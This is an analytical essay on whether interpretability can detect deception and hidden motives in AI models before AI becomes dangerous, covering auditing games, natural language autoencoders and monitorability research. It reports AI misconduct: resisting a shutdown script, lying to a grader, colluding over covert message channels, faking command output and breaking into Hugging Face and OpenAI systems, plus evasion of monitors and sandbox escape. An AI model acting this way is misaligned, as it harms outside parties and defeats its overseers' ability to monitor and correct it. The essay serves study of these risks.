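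Deception detectors are hard to evaluate because deceptive behaviour need not involve any intention to deceive. A dog that whines at the door when it does not need to go out has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. In one example, an AI model wrote summaries of loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit. If it was a habit and researchers labelled it as strategic deception, a detector that correctly did not flag it would be scored as wrong.

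Many existing tests have two other complications. Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional scenario, but the model may only be playing a part. And a prompt meant to make a model contradict what it believes may change the belief instead, in which case the answer is honest.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways to get labelled examples for testing a deception detector and found none sufficient. Researchers could label the examples using a model's written reasoning, but then every case of deception that the model did not write down would count as honest, and a detector that only picks up words about deceiving would get a perfect score. They could train a model to lie, but that may teach it only an automatic response. They could implant a false belief by training the model on documents in which the belief is true, but the model only sometimes adopts it, so they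 would have to check what the model believes, which was the original problem. A detector developed on simple cases might still work on strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether it does.

It is easier to test whether a tool detects other faults, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. A jailbreak either gets past the safeguards or fails, so researchers can label thousands of examples and measure the tool's error rates directly. Anthropic could probably establish that a tool detects most of these vulnerabilities well before it could establish the same for deception.

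### The case for partial detection

Amodei would presumably reply that every advance in interpretability still helps. That is correct, though limited. In the example above, even the 60% scan reduced the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to 4.5%, and few other safety measures can achieve as large a reduction.

An imperfect scan is more useful when its errors differ from those of other checks. Suppose a behavioural audit also has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the scan's. Both would miss only 16% of faulty models, and a model that passed both would have about a 1.9% chance of being faulty. If both miss the same models, the second check catches no additional faulty ones. Nanda similarly wrote that interpretability adds value even if it is no more accurate than other methods, provided its signal is not correlated with theirs.

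*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives another reason to value partial detection. If lie detectors catch many instances of deception during otherwise comprehensive evaluations, developers can find failures, correct them and try again, as they do in the rest of machine learning, instead of having to get alignment right the first time. The piece still describes deploying an untrusted model and relying on lie detection alone as risky.

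Repeated correction, however, makes the scan less reliable. Each time developers scan a model, fix what they find and scan again, a larger share of the remaining faults are ones the scan cannot detect. A clean final result is therefore weaker evidence that the model is free of faults than a clean first result would have been. Amodei recognised this, and advised developers not to use the scan too many times in a single training run to decide what to change. A developer who follows that advice gives up some of the benefit that FAR.AI describes in order to keep the scan reliable.

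Partial detection is therefore a good reason to do the research and use its results, but it does not show that the detection goal has been met. Someone who relies on a scan to justify releasing a model still has to know roughly what the scan misses.

### Evidence that would meet the goal

Anthropic came closer to a testable standard in a separate goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 October. It promised to use interpretability in audits in a way that produces "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and to test the audits on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The company had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability part. Under this standard, interpretability gets credit only for what it adds to behavioural tests. But the standard is much easier to meet than the detection goal, because a tool that finds one extra fault in twenty gives a meaningful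 signal.

Anthropic retired that goal on 19 October without having chosen a replacement. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards, and that the company tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

For a convincing test of the detection goal, Anthropic would publish a list of faults and a pass mark for each before seeing any results. An outside group would then take a set of current frontier models, plant a fault in some of them, and give the whole set to auditors who do not know which models are faulty. The sound models matter as much as the faulty ones, because without them an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model. A second team would audit the same models using only behavioural methods.

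The number of test models needed depends on how high a detection rate "reliably" requires. If auditors catch five faulty models out of five, that is fairly strong evidence that their sensitivity, the share of faulty models they catch, is above one half, since a method that catches only half would get all five about 3% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that sensitivity is above 95% would take 59 catches in a row, and 99% would take 299. Each of those models takes work to build, so a company could plausibly show in 2027 that it detects most problems and still be far from showing the reliability needed to clear a potentially dangerous model.

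Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Developers could check this by publishing a scan's findings before each release and then counting the serious faults it missed that users and researchers discover later. This method would still overstate the scan's sensitivity, because some faults would stay hidden, but it would test the scan on faults that nobody planted.

It would also help if the findings led to visible behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious probe reading will not persuade enough people to take strong action, but can help researchers find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves. Requiring visible misbehaviour is reasonable when the scan reports a fault, but the requirement cannot apply to a clean result, which predicts only that nobody will find anything.

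Reviewers may eventually have to consider whether they can trust interpretability evidence produced by AI. AI models already label most of the features that interpretability researchers study. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers apply very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated it. If a scan relied on one model's reports about another, developers would also need to test the reporting model for deception.

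## How close interpretability has come to the goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game that is the closest exercise to a real test of the detection goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and challenged other researchers, who did not know the objective, to find it. Anthropic has since reused the model to compare auditing tools, and that comparison is the most direct evidence of what interpretability adds to an audit.

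### A model with a hidden objective

The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective is to write whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. Developers build reward models because people cannot rate every answer during a chatbot's training. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores answers in their place, and the altered Haiku's objective exploits a weakness in this method.

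*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired the objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who chats with the model for a while may well notice that it favors chocolate in recipes, but to win the game the auditor has to find the one motive behind all the odd habits.

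Auditors had succeeded before, but they relied on access to the training data. The clearest sign of this comes from an AI auditing agent that Bricken and colleagues built. The agent could find the motive when its sparse autoencoder was trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed when that text left them out. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. An auditor of a real model could not count on finding such documents because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the documents behind a fault may be extremely rare, or no particular documents may be responsible.

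### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which does not need those documents. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is designed to rebuild an activation, but from a few short paragraphs of English.

It has two modules, which both start out as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation, h, and writes a description of it, z. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, AR(z). Training pushes both modules to reduce the squared distance between the original and the copy:

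error = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately, the description must contain much of the activation's information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on readable English summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was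 in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce a private code.

They then returned to the auditing game and had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the altered Haiku with various sets of tools. This time the researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text that contained none of the invented documents. Without access to the training data, an agent with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of runs. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations behind the answer, which included phrases such as "known reward model biases".

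That is at least a fourfold improvement on a task at which the other tools almost always failed, but it is far from detecting most problems, since the agent missed the motive in about six runs out of seven. Running it repeatedly might help. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one found the motive would be between 72% and 80%. But somebody would have to recognise the right report among the ten, and runs that use the same tool on the same model probably tend to fail for the same reasons.

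The researchers also chose which layer to examine using knowledge they would lack with an unfamiliar model. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias in a layer just before the middle of the network, so they had the autoencoder read that layer. The output of autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Every run also examined a misaligned model, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would wrongly call an aligned model misaligned.

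The experiment also tested text search of the training data, which does not involve looking inside the model. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder then added nothing. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from there and spent most of their time searching it. The autoencoder did help those agents. Text search can therefore be enough if the documents that caused the fault exist and the auditor knows where to look. Interpretability is most useful when one of those conditions fails.

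### What the descriptions revealed about newer models

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, when nobody had planted an answer for them to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to people who had written only in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts. In each, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is strong confirmation because it does not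 depend on the autoencoder.

In another case, which looked more sinister, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own figure, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model stated its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. They may well be right, but the circuit tracing showed only where the number came from, not whether the model planned to deceive.

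In training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers came closer to the deceptive thoughts that Amodei had worried about in 2025. The model was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to the script saying it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations suggested a likely motive, since they mentioned a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the written output, though a careful reader of the script could have seen that the line was false.

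These descriptions can be wrong, however. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Anyone can catch that error by checking the passage, but claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way. Claims about the text were more reliable when they described a general theme or recurred across several neighbouring words. The researchers apply the same rules of thumb to claims about thoughts, but cannot confirm that the rules hold there.

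They faced the same difficulty in measuring whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. They picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from each of the model's responses and read a description of the activation at each one. If any description mentioned a test, they counted the transcript as test-aware. In an evaluation of destructive coding, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions indicated suspicion in 16% of transcripts. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations.

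Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the belief that it was in a test and fell when they pushed them the other way. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests usually lowered it. The tool therefore seems to detect something real, but its percentages are better for comparing two tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less suspicion than the model expressed in writing, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long.

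The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's 2026 tools, is much simpler. A Jacobian is a table of numbers recording how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over N positions in a large body of text:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

Researchers use this average to translate a middle layer's activations into the concepts that the model represents there. Some positions contribute mostly noise, but a plain average weights all positions equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations into clusters, computes a table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They presented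 this as preliminary work and gave no error rates in the note. The lens is still attractive for monitoring because applying one fixed table per layer takes far less compute than having a second language model write a description.

### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and the weak results helped persuade it to give up on full reverse-engineering. At first, the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations. In the December 2025 announcement, Smith and colleagues wrote that they had learned little this way, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. They had expected a probe built from autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Attempts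 to make a model forget information also gave poor results.

Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, described where the tool works and where it does not. Sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors beat them. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, or subtract from them, to change its behaviour.)

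His main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the much more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better.

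Interpretability researchers used this method to fix an audit that had stopped working, even though they understood little about the model. But the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. Subtracting a direction can also have side effects, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to verify that a change in behaviour comes only from the model's reduced suspicion.

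They also gave reasons that go beyond sparse autoencoders. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, that of large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and it took seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two to five. It did not rule out success at full reverse-engineering with more time and investment.

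Two commenters on the post by Smith and colleagues criticized the announcement for different reasons. One argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their expected impact, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The other, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed the field for staying with one approach for so long. If breakthroughs do depend on open-ended curiosity, the team's change of course makes a full diagnostic scan less likely, even if the team does useful work in the meantime.

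Nanda had already lowered his expectations by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He described a case in which his team had expected to need interpretability but did not. A model working on maths problems had interfered with a script that would have shut it down. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed to be trying to finish its task. To test this, the colleague changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the model stopped resisting completely.

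Nanda also warned that people easily misread interpretability results. In a well-known experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave directions to the tower that included a train to Rome. The edit had probably added a new fact so strong that it drowned out the old one, rather than replacing the old one as it seemed to. After a sentence about loving the Eiffel Tower, the edited model would answer "Rome" when asked where Barack Obama was born. This matters for safety because a developer who believes it has removed knowledge of biological weapons from a model may only have suppressed it, and anyone with full control of the model could probably bring it back.

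A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave different reasons for its own change of direction. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it as it happens. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking", a question well suited to interpretability. The team also worries that models are doing more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team's new priorities therefore include monitoring for misalignment that a model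 does not put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

This account is more encouraging than Google DeepMind's because it describes interpretability as a working part of safety practice. But Anthropic needs the tools more now because the older methods are failing, and that need is not evidence that the tools are reliable.

### The case that networks are already legible

Much of the pessimism about fully understanding neural networks comes from the belief that their parts are too tangled to read. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this belief was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to create the belief. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In an image model called InceptionV1, a feature for cars appeared to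 spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network had stored the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no published circuit in which a feature is stored across unrelated neurons and then read back out.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of sizes, although the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret if superposition had been the original's problem. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, so that a single car neuron in a small network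 covered what several specialised ones did in a large network.

His figures for language models are more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He thinks most neurons that still look confusing have only extended their original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

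If Cammarata is right, researchers could study networks directly, without sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions lose information. That would remove one of Nanda's reasons for doubting that interpretability can become highly reliable. But Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. His percentages depend on how weak an activation he includes and what he counts as one job, and he advises readers not to rely too heavily on any single score.

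The title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* shows how divided opinion is. Researchers at Anthropic were still working from the older view in August 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the premise that single neurons contribute to several features at once. It also raises a problem that clear labels would not solve. A model's components communicate through a channel with too few dimensions to keep all their signals apart, so the weights can make two components look strongly connected when they never interact in practice. The paper predates Cammarata's essay and is not a reply to it, but it shows that knowing what each part responds to is only a step towards knowing how the parts work together.

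Even by Cammarata's own figures, nobody would understand 20,000 to 40,000 of every million poles. A fault could also lie outside the neurons that look strange, because a hidden motive could be a pattern across many neurons that each have a harmless-sounding label. A good test of his approach would be to give auditors only his neuron-level methods and see whether they could find the hidden motive in the altered Haiku.

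### Models that are harder to monitor

Meanwhile, models are becoming harder to oversee from outside. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. The monitor is usually another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

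According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

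In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and did not test how often models would try to escape unprompted.

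Reasoning that a model does not write down still has to take place in its activations, so white-box monitoring is the natural replacement for monitoring written reasoning. The most expressive tool, the natural language autoencoder, is not ready for that job. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's transcript can be far longer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on about 1,300 written transcripts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

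凤凰网 also reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is watching them. An auditor can try to steer a model away from suspecting that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. But as models come to suspect tests more often, an audit's result depends more on whether the steering worked.

### What auditors can detect in December 2026

Interpretability tools currently work best on faults that people have already noticed or can name. Researchers can use probes to monitor for faults they know how to label. If a model has done something strange, they can often use natural language autoencoders and circuit tracing to suggest why, and can sometimes confirm the explanation with the training data or another experiment. This is already valuable to companies that have to fix their models.

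The tools are much weaker at finding a motive that nobody suspects. The 12 to 15% success rate comes from tests on a small model with a motive that researchers had written down in English. Real motives may be harder to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words, so their tool could miss it even if other white-box methods could find it. No tool can yet support a claim that a model has no hidden motive.

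Anthropic has not reached its detection goal for deception and hidden motives. Even on a loose reading of that goal, reaching it by the end of 2027 would require auditors to go from finding about one hidden motive in seven to finding well over half, in models far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is possible, since auditors found fewer than one in thirty with the tools available before natural language autoencoders. But the models they examine in 2027 will also do more of their reasoning without writing it out and be quicker to identify a possible test.

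## Whether understanding will arrive before danger

The justification requires interpretability to be good enough before AI becomes dangerous, not necessarily today, and nobody knows when either will happen. A short calculation shows how likely interpretability is to come first under Amodei's own forecasts.

### A simple model of the race

Suppose that in every year until understanding arrives, it has the same chance of arriving, and that the same is true of danger. Let u be the median wait for understanding, the time within which it has a 50% chance of arriving, and let d be the median wait for danger. Halving a median wait doubles the chance of arrival at any given moment, so the probability that understanding comes first is

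P = (1/u) / (1/u + 1/d) = d / (u + d)

Counting from April 2025, Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years for the full diagnostic scan gives a median wait for understanding, u, of 7.5 years. His earliest dates for powerful AI, 2026 or 2027, give a median wait for danger, d, of about 2 years. Danger then has a 29% chance of arriving in any given year, and understanding has a 9% chance. The probability that understanding arrives first is d/(u + d), or 2/9.5, which is about 21%. If the detection goal is enough, and 2027 is the median date for reaching it, u falls to 2 and the probability rises to 50%.

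The 21% figure probably understates Amodei's case. His strong bet on having the scan within 10 years suggests odds well above even. If he meant an 80% chance, the median wait for the scan is about 4.3 years, and understanding arrives first 32% of the time. Setting d, the median wait for powerful AI, to two years also treats an early date as a median. If that wait is four years instead, the chance rises to 48%, so a sympathetic reading of the 2025 essay gives understanding roughly even odds of arriving first. The 50% figure is generous because it treats a company's target as an even bet and assumes that detecting most problems is enough to make a dangerous model safe.

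Among other simplifications, the formula treats the chance of success as constant, although it should grow over time because research builds on earlier research. If both chances start at zero and rise in proportion to the time elapsed, the formula becomes d²/(u² + d²), and the 21% drops to 7%. Constant chances also imply that if danger arrives first, the median wait for understanding is still 7.5 years from that day, as if the earlier work had achieved nothing.

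The formula also assumes that the two dates are independent, but a frightening accident could bring money and people into interpretability, and a better understanding of models could help developers make them more capable. The formula's crudest assumption is that danger arrives at a single moment, whereas harm from AI comes in degrees and some of it has already happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

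In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. During the test, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the events for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

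OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, intending each to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were told to use did not give access to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents found that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

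Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking in. They could have submitted it and passed, but some had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days on large joint projects meant to fool one. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to gather information for the group.

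The agents turned to Hugging Face partly to look for details of the grader. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it got the company's servers to reveal private data, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on them. About 700 agents took part. Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

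OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert finally led to an investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a different internal model in a separate test that day found key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

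The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did. A few agents refused to join in. In one exchange, an agent asked the group's permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a computer the agents had hacked, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

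### Whether looking inside would have helped

The investigators worked from 1.2 million message board entries, transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Henry noted that the investigators' report does not mention activations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own review, which used written reasoning, actions and final outputs. Somebody at OpenAI may still have looked inside the model. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, whose scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

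In this incident, at least, people could have seen that something was wrong without looking inside the models. OpenAI had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It says that the version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, knowing what to look for. But people had also seen signs of the problem. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff responding to an alert connected suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

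So harm came before understanding, but a lack of interpretability was not the cause. OpenAI had methods that would probably have caught the attack but did not use them, and its staff misjudged what they saw. A better scan would have faced the same two obstacles, since someone would still have had to run it on an unreleased research model during a capability test and then act on the result.

The incident is stronger evidence for interpretability when one considers a model that does not write down its plans. These agents wrote down nearly everything, but newer models can do more of their reasoning unwritten. The agents were also learning to falsify the other main source of evidence, the recorded output of their commands. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent faked this output in small tests of a technique meant to fool the grader. An agent can fake a command's output without changing the activations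 that went into writing it, so a record of those activations would have been a useful check.

Interpretability could also help explain why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the model's successor may be in use.

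### What counts as danger, and when it might come

If danger means AI agents harming people outside the company that runs them, it has already arrived before understanding. Few people who worry about AI would use such a low threshold. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, and Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, describes it as a major warning shot that might be the last. Amodei was more worried about equally misaligned but more capable agents. In September 2026 he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

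How soon more capable agents arrive depends on the speed of AI progress, which has increased. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, starting around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, when METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks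 with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

These are mostly software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how much weight people put on the measure, which many cite as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The criticism matters less here than for a forecast about jobs, because the July attack was a long software task.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

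The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines that month. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, which is limited support for so large a revision.

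Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), assuming it happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before the attack and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

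The midpoint of Amodei's forecast for the full scan is late 2032, just under six years from now. The table uses that wait and three of these dates in the formula.

| Danger means | Rough median date | Chance that the full scan comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that could take over the internet (Amodei) | mid-2027 | 8% |
| AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks (AI Futures Project) | end of 2027 | 16% |
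| AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 80% |

Amodei said only that such agents "could" exist by then, so the 8% is too low if he meant an early date. The 80% is too high as a measure of safety, because an AI system can do great harm without mastering every office job. The July agents could not do every office job, yet they broke into a well-defended company. The truth is probably nearer the upper rows of the table. Still, anyone who is confident that the panel is right and that only its milestone is dangerous has little reason to fear that danger will arrive before understanding.

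Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect more time. They agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. The argument is convincing for effects that depend on adoption, since a hospital or a bank takes years to hand work over to AI and can stop if the results are bad. But slow adoption is little protection against accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which had not adopted anything. The agents reached it from a test inside the developer.

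### Whether AI will speed up interpretability too

The usual answer to these odds is that AI will also speed up interpretability. Pachocki's hope for automated alignment researchers at OpenAI is one version of this, and AI already labels features and runs audits. The answer is correct as far as it goes. But if AI makes both kinds of research k times faster, both median waits shrink by the same factor:

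P = (d/k) / (u/k + d/k) = d / (u + d)

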